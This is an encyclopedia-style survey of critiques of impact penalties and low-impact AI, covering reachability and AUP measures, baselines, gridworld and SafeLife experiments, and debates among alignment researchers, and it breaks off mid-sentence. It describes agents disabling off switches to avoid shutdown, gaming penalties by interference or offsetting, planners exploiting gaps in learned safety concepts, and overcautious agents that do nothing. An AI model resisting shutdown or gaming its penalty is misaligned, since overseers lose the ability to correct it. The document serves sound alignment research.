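# Critiques of impact measures and low-impact AI as an alignment strategy

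## How an impact penalty is meant to keep an AI safe

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI's action changes the world, or changes what remains achievable in it. Designers can multiply the score by a weight and subtract the result, the impact penalty, from the reward the AI earns for its task. The AI then has a reason to do the task while changing little else. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, took up the idea in the 2010s as a safeguard in case designers get the AI's goal wrong. Stuart Armstrong, Victoria Krakovna and Alex Turner did much of the research. Critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, argue that such a penalty still requires knowledge of human values, or makes the AI useless, or leaves a capable AI harmful ways to keep its score low. Krakovna and Armstrong also raised some of the strongest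 objections.

Armstrong's first suggestions drew little response for about five years. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, recalls a survey of the early literature that covered four papers, including Armstrong's own. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, the two proposals that now dominate the discussion, came soon afterwards.

### What the reward leaves out

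Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the designer who writes the reward must specify both what the agent should do and what it should not do. The list of things not to do is longer. Someone who wants a robot to carry a box across a room will remember to reward the box's arrival, but probably won't write a penalty for breaking each vase on the way. If there is no penalty for breaking a vase and walking through it saves a step, the agent walks through it. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not require.

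*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the reward that the designer really wants as the sum of a task part and an environment part. Designers get the environment part wrong more often, because it would have to cover everything that can happen outside the task. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can serve as a rough substitute for the environment part.

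In *Low impact*, an article on the reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose task is to paint all cars pink. It might do so with self-replicating nanotechnology that keeps replicating after the last car is pink. Forbidding bad plans one by one requires deciding which effects are bad, and that depends on human values, which are complicated and fragile. A list of forbidden effects also has gaps, which start to matter when the AI gains the ability to affect new things. The hope is that "have fewer side effects", unlike "have no bad effects", has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

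Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described the same ambition on the podcast AXRP in 2021 as "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that an agent that does not do exactly what people want could at least avoid turning everything into paperclips. The penalty offers this protection only if it still works when the attempt to teach the AI human values has failed. This is the reason for wanting a value-agnostic measure, one computed without information about what humans care about, though Krakovna now doubts that such a measure can also be useful.

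The general form is short. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each time step

total reward = r − λ · d(s; b)

where r is the task reward, s the actual state of the world and b the baseline, the state with which one compares it. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s and b into a number. The penalty weight λ (β in their notation) sets how much that number counts against the task. Lindner and colleagues find that most proposals in the literature fit this pattern, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since carried it over to language-model agents.

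An impact penalty is subtracted from the agent's reward, instead of prohibiting damage outright, because some tasks require damage. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid it, however large the reward. A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shortcut is not enough to justify breaking a vase.

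### What to compare the world with

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well where the agent is the only source of change. Elsewhere, ordinary events such as clock hands moving and people eating lunch also count as deviation. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a conveyor-belt restaurant in which a dish of sushi travels towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nothing can bring the starting state back, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt first. Interference means preventing changes that the AI did not cause, as in this example, in order to keep the world at the baseline.

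In 2017, Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the actual world with the one that would exist if nobody had ever switched the AI on. Later work mostly uses a similar baseline, the inaction baseline, in which the agent is present but does nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. This baseline creates a different problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is moving along a belt towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent that rescues it deviates from the baseline and is penalized at every step for as long as the vase stays whole. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, which means undoing the consequences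 of one's own actions to return to the baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. At each step, this baseline is the world that would exist if the agent had taken all its previous actions but skipped the latest one, so the penalty counts each action only once. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline has the vase standing safely beside the belt, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

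Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed damage. If an agent sets a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Both groups therefore project the two branches forward, with the agent idle in each, and compare the outcomes.

In a revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues adopted Turner's stepwise baseline, preferring it to the other two. Krakovna no longer does, because of an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and, unless it closes the door, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for that future breakage when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards does not reduce that penalty, because an open door has become the default. Yet closing the door is also a form of offsetting, and a desirable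 one. On AXRP, Krakovna leaned towards returning to the plain inaction baseline and using the task reward to handle harmful cases of offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment in which the rescued vase is intact.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field still needs a new baseline. They add that doing nothing is not always safe. An agent driving on a highway would crash if it did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline crash would have spilled it anyway.

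### Lost states and lost abilities

The deviation measure needs as much care as the baseline. A natural first choice is to penalise unreachability, the difficulty of getting back from the actual state s to the baseline state b. This penalty is 1 − R(s; b), where R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the shortest path takes N steps, R is γ to the power N, where γ is a discount factor just below 1, so distant states count as less reachable. Without discounting, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot. In both versions, any irreversible act raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no additional penalty for breaking a hundred.

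Krakovna's relative reachability looks at every possible state instead of only the baseline state:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. For each state x, the formula takes the reachability of x from the baseline minus its reachability from the actual state, and sets any gain to zero. Impact is then the average loss of reachability across all states.

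Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each one, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

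Turner and colleagues divide the result by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) so that it doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. They then multiply it by λ and subtract it from the task reward. The formula uses the stepwise baseline, since ∅ stands for skipping the current action.

The argument for using arbitrary goals is that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint hinders every objective that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders everything one could have made with it. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many random goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, which nobody has managed to write down. Turner and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Five random functions were enough in their small test worlds, whereas they reason that if abilities were unrelated, one would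 have to generate an enormous number before finding one that resembles "don't have side effects".

Relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP counts both gains and losses. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in capability with shutdown in mind. If people will switch the agent off unless it prevents them, disabling the switch raises every Qᵢ compared with doing nothing, because a switched-off agent cannot pursue any goals. AUP registers a very large impact in this case, while a measure of losses alone registers none. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can also keep the agent from making changes people would welcome.

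Either proposal could use the other's choice of direction, and Krakovna and colleagues treat both as members of one family. If AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state, which is to be in that state, it comes close to relative reachability. In practice, AUP needs less computation, because it requires one value function per goal, while exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which is infeasible beyond toy problems. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a single learned auxiliary reward was enough to discourage side effects in larger simulated worlds.

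### A vase in four states

A small example shows how the parts work together. The world has two positions, A and B, and one vase that is either intact or broken, which makes four states. The agent starts at A with the vase intact and receives a reward of 1 for reaching B. The direct route breaks the vase, and a detour that spares it reduces the reward by 0.1. The penalty is undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise baseline.

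While the vase is whole, the agent can reach all four states. Once it is broken, the agent can reach only the two states with a broken vase. Two of the four reachabilities have dropped from 1 to 0, so the impact is 2/4 = 0.5, and the agent pays for it once. Moving between A and B costs nothing extra, because the agent can always move back. The two routes are worth:

- direct: 1 − 0.5λ
- detour: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

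The agent spares the vase when λ is greater than 0.2. If a task with the same reward of 1 instead requires breaking the vase, the only alternative is to do nothing and receive 0, so the agent goes ahead when 1 − 0.5λ is positive, or λ is below 2. With any λ between 0.2 and 2, the agent behaves as intended in both tasks, even though the formula has no term specifically for vases.

The range of workable λ values depends on the rewards. If the detour reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, λ would have to exceed 1. If the detour cancelled the entire task reward, no λ would both prevent the breakage and leave the task worth doing, which illustrates how hard λ is to set. The size of the penalty also depends on the baseline. Under plain inaction, the agent would incur the 0.5λ penalty again at every step after the breakage, adding up to 5λ over ten such steps.

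One weakness of relative reachability, in this undiscounted and unweighted form, is that each additional broken vase adds only half as much impact as the last. With two vases there are eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for an impact of 0.5 as before, and breaking both puts six out of reach, for an impact of 0.75. In general, breaking k vases gives an impact of 1 − (1/2)^k, so the tenth adds about a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback, which would bring human preferences back into the measure.

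### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in four gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward expected from each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration. The researchers used a perfect model of the environment to compute the outcomes of doing nothing. They combined the baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and AUP's measure, and counted either losses alone or both losses and gains. They tested each measure with and without discounting, except AUP's, which they tested only with discounting. They averaged each result over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired behaviour.

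| World | Undesired behaviour | Near 1 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it | All measures with the inaction or stepwise inaction baseline | Relative reachability and AUP with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | All measures with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline | With the inaction baseline: discounted relative reachability, and any measure that counts changes in both directions |
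| Box | Pushing a box into a corner, where it stays stuck | Relative reachability and AUP with every baseline | Unreachability with every baseline |
| Survival | Disabling an off switch | All measures with the starting-state baseline; with inaction, relative reachability and AUP when they count both directions | With the inaction baseline: relative reachability and AUP when they count only losses |

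Only the Box world tests whether a penalty prevents ordinary damage. An agent with no penalty scored 0, because the shortest path to the goal runs through the box and jams it in the corner. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither path allows a return to the exact starting position, so unreachability gives both the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability gives the shorter path a larger penalty, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

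The agent without a penalty already scored 0.8 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world. These two worlds are tests of whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour, and several versions of the penalty did. Krakovna has since lost some enthusiasm for the Vase world. The agent is rewarded once for rescuing the vase and loses nothing if the vase then breaks, and in the first version it exploited this by putting the vase on and off the belt. The offsetting that remained may be due more to a badly written reward than to the penalty.

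The off-switch results support Turner's reason for counting gains, but Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline in the Survival world, which broke an assumption in the way they computed delayed effects. Turner and colleagues had tested AUP with that baseline in five gridworlds of their own. When the penalty counted both gains and losses and used a nine-step look-ahead, the agent left the off-switch alone and behaved well in the other four worlds too. The agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses. It also did so without the look-ahead, because comparing acting with not acting over a single step missed most of the effect of avoiding shutdown.

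Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with the inaction baseline and penalized only losses of reachability. It failed the off-switch and offsetting tests, but they expect it would pass all five tests with their own design choices. These experiments are therefore poor evidence for measuring impact by goals rather than states. Krakovna's summary post, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, reports that the two separately built sets of experiments mostly agree. They differ only on the starting-state baseline, which passed the off-switch test in Krakovna's runs and failed it in Turner's.

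Krakovna and colleagues call these small gridworlds simplistic and offer the results as a proof of concept. Barnett was unsure that the gridworld tests mattered much and found the intuitive arguments for each measure more persuasive. For every penalty in every world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight λ, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. The performance score was hidden from the agent and reflected what the researchers actually wanted, including safe behaviour. A score near 1 therefore means that at least one of the eight weights worked well. A designer who had not already worked out what counts as damage would have had no such score for choosing λ.

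## Can harmful change be told from harmless change without human values?

Outside the laboratory, an impact measure would have to tell harmful from harmless change by itself. Yudkowsky, Armstrong and several others doubt that any formula can do this without information about what people value.

### Consequences that people want

Finishing a task has consequences of its own. If an AI cures cancer, patients notice that they feel better, hospitals lose income and the world's population rises. Nobody wants the AI to prevent these effects, for example by killing enough people to keep the death rate constant. But a rule that exempts everything that follows from the completed task would also exempt an AI that paints cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, because their further replication follows from the paint job. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that the obvious difference is that people are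 content with the consequences of the cure but not with those of the paint job. A measure that relies on this difference needs human values, which choosing low impact over "low badness" was meant to avoid.

Yudkowsky considers a value-neutral measure that would permit the typical consequences of a task and penalize the unusual ones. Most ways of painting a car pink let people see that it is pink, and very few set off runaway nanomachines, so the measure would permit the first effect and penalize the second. But an AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should release as little radioactivity as it can, even if a typical shutdown would release more. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a better criterion exists. Without one, people could list the few consequences they want from a task and have the AI minimize the rest. Or they could use an impact measure only to rank a plan's effects by size, so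 that human operators learn of every large one.

However, the size of a change can be a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its rate of production. Its designers penalize the mass of waste relative to an idle plant. If one reaction yields the product with a lot of oxygen and another yields it with a small quantity of poison, the penalty steers the AI towards the poison. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste. An impact penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost. The designers could penalize toxicity instead of mass, but they would then be telling the AI what to protect.

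Rohin Shah uses the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had valued human supremacy at board games above nearly everything else, that victory would have been a catastrophe, even though the program, the matches and their physical effects could have been the same. A value-agnostic measure would give both worlds the same score, so any limit based on it must either block AlphaGo in our world or allow the catastrophe in the other.

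### Buckets, molecules and weather

Whether a change is reversible depends on what people value, though reversibility seems a better test of harm than size, since a broken vase stays broken. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water in its way. The robot would cross fastest by kicking the bucket into the pool, where the water has a slightly different balance of salts. If any water will do, the robot can undo the kick by refilling the bucket from the pool. If a factory needs the original balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, nothing can restore it. A robot that avoided every irreversible change somebody could conceivably care about would never move, because nearly every action causes one.

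Krakovna replied that λ can reflect how much the errand matters. If there is a fire on the far side of the pool, a low λ lets the robot kick the bucket. This accounts for the value of the task relative to the water, but accounting for the value of the water itself requires extra weight on particular states or goals. Cost can partly stand in for that value. Losing the factory's salt mixture sets back any goal that needs it by roughly the cost of mixing it again, so a measure based on goals would penalize the loss of an expensive mixture more than the loss of a cheap one. The penalty for losing the bath water would be small because it would cost almost nothing to imitate.

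Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, extends the difficulty to any computer that does important work. The computer gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually alters the weather. People who wait for its results do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. A useful AI therefore changes the physical course of the world a great deal even when it does no harm. Filan finds it hard to see how an impact measure could work unless it describes the world in nearly the terms people use to judge it. An AI would probably have to learn those terms from humans, much as it would learn their values, and designers could then teach it the values and drop the penalty. Filan calls this more an impression than a belief.

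Krakovna puts irrelevant detail first among the threats to impact measures. An AI that could not detect individual molecules would ignore much of this detail, but it might also miss a poisonous gas. Describing the world in human concepts would not exclude effects on the weather or on which children are born, because people do regard a world with different children as a different world. People avoid being paralyzed by such effects only because they can't predict them and don't hold themselves responsible for them.

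Butterfly effects pose a harder problem for an AI that predicts better than people do. If the penalty counts them, every action may incur the maximum, and the penalty no longer influences which one the AI picks. Yudkowsky remarks that since the AI will disturb all the air molecules anyway, it might as well arrange them into a hurricane somewhere useful. This failure could stay hidden during training, while the AI still has a crude model in which most actions leave most of the world untouched. If the penalty ignores butterfly effects, the AI gains a reason to use them deliberately.

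Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing probabilities instead of single histories. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a given day next year, with or without the AI, so an AI that merely stirs the air leaves the forecast unchanged and incurs no penalty. A hurricane aimed at a city would change the forecast, and so would poison in a reservoir, which raises the chance that somebody dies even if no one can tell who. Lindner and colleagues thought the idea promising in 2021 but knew of no one who had implemented it. It would deal with much of the problem of chaotic effects, but it doesn't determine which changes in probability matter.

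### Impact as a change in what agents can do

Turner thinks these objections start from a mistaken idea of impact. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, suggests defining bad impact as a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals. On this definition, a change in the position of particles matters only to the extent that it changes what somebody can do. For example, a $20,000 bonus matters as much to someone who doesn't know what matter is made of as it does to a physicist.

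Relative reachability can give the maximum impact score to a change that takes almost nothing away from anyone. One such change would be to rotate a vast shell of the observable universe by 180 degrees, in a region that nobody can ever reach. It gets the maximum score because it makes every previously reachable state unreachable. Yet most people would say that ruining the Earth, apart from what the person judging needs to survive, was the bigger event.

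Turner answers Shah along the same lines. People who lose to AlphaGo can switch it off and go on pursuing their other goals. Turner argues that real catastrophes destroy the ability to pursue many different goals, so a measure could detect them without information about which goal is the right one. He doubts that people have goals that a single defeat would ruin forever. One possible counterexample is the goal that an AI never cause extreme suffering, even in a simulation, and Turner grants that AUP does nothing about suffering inside the AI's own computations.

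The definition refers to human goals, but AUP measures the agent's own ability to pursue auxiliary goals, so the two need to be connected. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Turner argued that if people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. Designers also know what actions the agent can take, while nobody knows how to write down everything a human can do. Turner admitted that the connection is imprecise, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

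Wei Dai observes that AUP seems to lower the aim from avoiding harmful side effects to avoiding catastrophic ones. An AI with no other safeguard would then be unfit for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget, which are not worth the smaller harms. The bucket example supports his point, because losing the bath water grieves one person but leaves nearly every other goal intact, and so falls outside Turner's account of catastrophe.

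### Random goals in small worlds

AUP's gridworlds supply the main evidence that arbitrary goals can protect things nobody mentioned. Turner and colleagues generated each auxiliary reward function by giving every state of the board a random number between 0 and 1. By default, they used 30 such functions and a λ of 0.67. One of their worlds has the same trap as the Box world, with a crate in place of the box, and in another the direct path runs into a pacing person. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal. If it caused the side effect, the researchers deducted 2 from a performance score hidden from the agent.

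An ordinary learner jammed the crate and bumped into the person. AUP agents reached the goal without doing either, although nothing in their objective referred to crates or people. A version that had no model of the world and learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes also reached the goal without doing either.

A state on these boards consisted of the positions of a few objects. The designers had included almost nothing irrelevant, so a random goal was almost certain to depend on the crate.

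The effect of irrelevant detail can be calculated by starting with a vase that is either intact or broken. A goal gives each state a random number between 0 and 1, and if travel time is ignored, the agent can collect the highest number among the states it can reach. The expected highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1). While the vase is intact, the agent can reach both states and can expect 2/3. Once the vase is broken, the agent has only one state left and can expect 1/2. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the expected value by 1/6.

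If the agent can also freely flip ten switches that nobody cares about, it can reach 2,048 states while the vase is intact and 1,024 after breaking it, and the expected loss falls to about 0.0005. A larger λ could compensate for the smaller loss. But random goals of this kind give every detail the same weight. Permanently jamming one switch also leaves 1,024 states, so the expected loss is exactly the same as for breaking the vase.

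Krakovna expects random goals in the real world to mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner responded by asking about a single auxiliary goal that ignores molecules, the goal of staying switched on, and Krakovna agreed that it avoids this problem. But an agent with only that auxiliary goal would be penalized for disabling its off switch, while it could still break vases and anything else that doesn't affect its survival.

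The alternative is to state the auxiliary goals in suitable terms. On the AXRP podcast, Filan suggested to Turner that in a world of gas particles, a measure should track temperature and pressure rather than the position of every molecule. Turner preferred goals about objects, in the same format as the task reward. He agreed that designers who want to use AUP for everyday side effects must at least specify which kinds of variables humans care about.

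In later experiments with a single learned auxiliary reward, a neural network produced the reward by compressing the agent's observations into one number. This is some evidence that data can supply the variables, though the designers of the simulated worlds had already chosen what the agent could observe. For worlds that the agent sees only in part, Turner and colleagues speculated that a few auxiliary goals somewhat relevant to the task would be enough. An agent that had first learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets would then avoid disturbing any of these in a more ambitious job. People have to choose those lessons, and their choice reflects what they want the agent to leave alone.

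### Borrowing some human preferences

Krakovna did not think it very important in itself for an impact measure to be value-agnostic. In Krakovna's view, an impact measure is worth having if designing it is easier than teaching an AI human values in general. Armstrong agreed entirely. Armstrong had used the bucket example to argue that low impact requires some human preferences, but never thought it required all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact.

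Krakovna's example is a method that Shah and colleagues published in 2019, which infers human preferences from the state of the world, since people were acting on it before the AI arrived. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that people have taken care to avoid it. The method treats preferences as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of intact vases, and looks for the weights that best explain how people's past actions could have led to the state that the AI finds. These weights serve as an impact measure, and nobody has to answer questions or give demonstrations.

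The method needs a list of features, and it can learn little about things that have never required people's effort. If someone has left a bucket of water unguarded in a walkway, the water probably isn't precious to them. But a robot that relied on this inference would wrongly treat the water as unimportant when its owner was merely careless.

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, would let the AI learn the whole distinction between harmful and harmless change from human judgments. In reply to Yudkowsky's article, he described an agent that avoids a change if it predicts that a person would call the change problematic. Suppose the agent can't learn the concept of an important change but can learn that of a big one. If one big change in a hundred is important, the agent can at least give each big change a 1% chance of being important, and a reasonable learner will do no worse. It therefore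 gets whatever protection a measure of size would offer, without anyone having to write the measure down. An agent that predicts badly will be unsure about many changes and can respond by being cautious.

Yudkowsky's answer concerned rare cases. People can check only so many proposals. If ten checkers each do four careful and forty quick checks a day, they check 440 proposals and miss a catastrophic act that the AI ranks as the thousandth most worrying. An AI that learns from labelled examples may also learn an odd approximation of "important" that works until new options become available, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. The AI's planner would push towards cases where the approximation fails. Yudkowsky would worry less if low impact had a core that people understood, because they would then know what the AI was generalizing.

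Christiano's 1% argument concerns overall accuracy, which gives little protection when a planner is searching for the exceptions. But a formula written by hand is exposed to the same search. People found the chemical plant and bucket exceptions to simple formulas just by thinking about them.

### Instructions in words

Developers of current language models have moved closer to Christiano's approach by describing the restraint they want in ordinary language and training the model to follow it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the harm from mistakes in carrying out a task. Models should take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A model asked to clean up a user's desktop might misunderstand and delete every file on it. To prevent such mistakes, the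 model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. If two of the highest-ranking rules conflict, it should default to inaction. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

Anthropic relies more on the model's character. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the model, Claude, to have good values and avoid unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. The summary in Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* begins with not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Turner hoped AUP would preserve something similar, the ability to correct an agent.

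An instruction to control side effects specifies no baseline or deviation measure, so the model has to judge from what it has learned about people whether an empty folder is the purpose of the job or damage. If somebody mentions the dead husband, the model has enough information to treat that bucket differently from the others, which no value-agnostic formula could do. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such judgment would hold up in situations unlike the model's training. In October 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

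## Does a penalty strong enough to be safe leave a useful AI?

Shah sees the dependence on human values as one part of a three-way conflict. People want an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), to be safe enough to rule out every catastrophic plan, and to leave the AI able to do useful things. Shah believes that no measure can satisfy all three demands, but offers neither a proof nor an argument that should convince most people. Shah still wants anyone who proposes a measure to explain how it avoids the conflict.

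### A measure that forbids everything

Turner listed criteria for a good impact measure, such as working for any goal in any environment and keeping the AI easy to correct and shut down. Shah responded with a useless measure that meets nearly all of them. Suppose the AI's utility, its score for the task, can never exceed 1, and doing nothing scores 0. The measure assigns a penalty of 0 to inaction and 2 to everything else. Any action then totals at most 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for inaction, so the AI does nothing.

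This measure clearly fails only one of Turner's criteria, that impact should be a natural rather than contrived concept. Turner's list also includes larger penalties for larger and less reversible changes. Shah counts those criteria as met, because an AI that never acts never makes such changes. The list had no requirement that the AI be able to do anything. When Turner pointed to the naturalness criterion, Shah replied that naturalness is a matter of taste, and that counting every departure from inaction as impact seems more natural than penalizing gains as well as losses, as AUP does.

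Turner mainly replied that nobody had yet named a goal that an AI using AUP could not pursue in some low-impact way. AUP blocks certain ways of reaching a goal, but the AI is useless only if no acceptable way remains. Shah tentatively suggested the goal of designing a robot to care for elderly people. AUP penalizes almost every action to some degree, and the design might also help people build a dangerous AI. Shah suspected that AUP would either block the project or be so lenient that it would permit a catastrophe when the AI had some other goal.

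AUP takes some account of what people want. If people would switch the AI off after seeing what it did, the action affects its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, so the AI has a reason to avoid it. Shah welcomed this but noted that it works mainly as a veto. The AI could not stop an asteroid that was about to wipe out humanity, even if it knew that people wanted the asteroid stopped. If AUP relied mainly on the AI's forecasts of approval, Shah would call it a way of learning human values. Turner answered that designers would not have to supply any learned values.

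Turner also urged great caution about claims that cover all possible measures, since it is hard to tell "this can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it yet". Turner thought such beliefs had already held the field back. One person had developed AUP in two months, and Turner did not claim that it was ready for very capable AI. Turner later stopped treating the long list of criteria as a guide and said that Shah's three were about right, but did not concede that they were impossible to meet.

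### Turning down the penalty

With Shah's flat penalty, lowering the penalty weight λ can't make an overcautious AI both useful and safe. The penalty for acting is 2λ, so the AI does nothing while λ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, acting becomes worthwhile, and because every action gets the same penalty, the AI picks whichever is best for the task, however harmful.

A better measure can leave a range of workable values, as in the vase example, where any λ between 0.2 and 2 would do. But the range can be narrow. Suppose an AI can do nothing, follow a careful plan with a task reward of 0.5 and an impact of 1, or follow a reckless plan with a reward of 1 and an impact of 2.1. The AI will choose the careful plan only when λ is between about 0.45 and 0.5. A designer who starts at 1 and lowers λ by 0.2 at a time will see the AI do nothing at 1, 0.8 and 0.6, then follow the reckless plan at 0.4. If the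 reckless plan had an impact of 2 or less, no λ would produce the careful plan. For any λ to work, the careful plan has to earn more reward per unit of impact than the reckless one, and that depends on the measure, not on λ.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warned of this jump. A designer might lower the penalty's weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. They also thought there may often be no safe range. Once people know that an AI has done something, they will report it and comment on it, and the news may affect economic policy or the future of AI development. If the AI can predict such effects, it has to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

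According to Lindner and colleagues, designers in practice often start with a high λ and reduce it until the AI behaves as they want. Lindner and colleagues add that λ usually also has to convert units, because the impact score and the task reward may be on unrelated scales, so a value that worked for one task may mean something different in another. Someone also has to judge whether the AI is behaving as desired. In Krakovna's gridworlds, the researchers used a hidden performance score to make that judgment when they chose among eight weights. The choice of λ therefore depends on human values even if the formula for impact contains none.

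Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objects to giving people a slider between "safety" and "capability" and hoping that they set it near "safety". Demski would prefer a theory that identified the best setting, or a method in which making the AI safer also made it better at doing what people want. Demski grants that these may be unattainable and that a backup plan would still be desirable, but prefers AIs that optimize less hard for that purpose. Turner's own list of possible reasons for pessimism includes a similar worry. If several groups have powerful AI that they can't align, the first to set the penalty too low, or to drop it, could cause the catastrophe that the others were avoiding.

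### What the penalty cost in SafeLife

How much a penalty reduces an agent's usefulness is partly an empirical question. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. In three tasks, the agent earns reward for building gray cells in marked areas, and in a fourth for removing red ones. The worlds also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have looked without the agent.

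The researchers compared AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, but had no penalty. They also tested a simple penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state. Most agents trained for five million steps.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects compared with no penalty | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | Higher | 28% | Less reward, similarly few side effects |
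| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |
| Building, with more green cells | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% | Less reward, far fewer side effects |

SafeLife's designers had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. That may be true for an agent that plays perfectly, but AUP improved the reward in two of the four tasks. The researchers who tested AUP suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. They tuned their settings only on the easy building task, and AUP protected the green cells less well in the other three.

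The agent's behavior here also depended on λ, which by default rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. The researchers started with a low λ because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned the task may learn to do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein's dial instead starts with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing. Starting low makes learning easier, but the penalty is then weakest when the agent knows least, and AUP does not prevent serious mistakes during training.

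SafeLife is therefore evidence that an AI can avoid ordinary damage without becoming much less useful. Shah's standard for safety is much stricter. It requires a measure that stops every catastrophic plan a capable AI might find, and checking whether an agent destroys green cells doesn't test that.

### Letting harm set the weight

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati proposed a way to adjust λ while the AI is working. Their method replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for a safe default action. The AI takes the action with the highest task score after subtracting λ times the penalty. Then λ changes:

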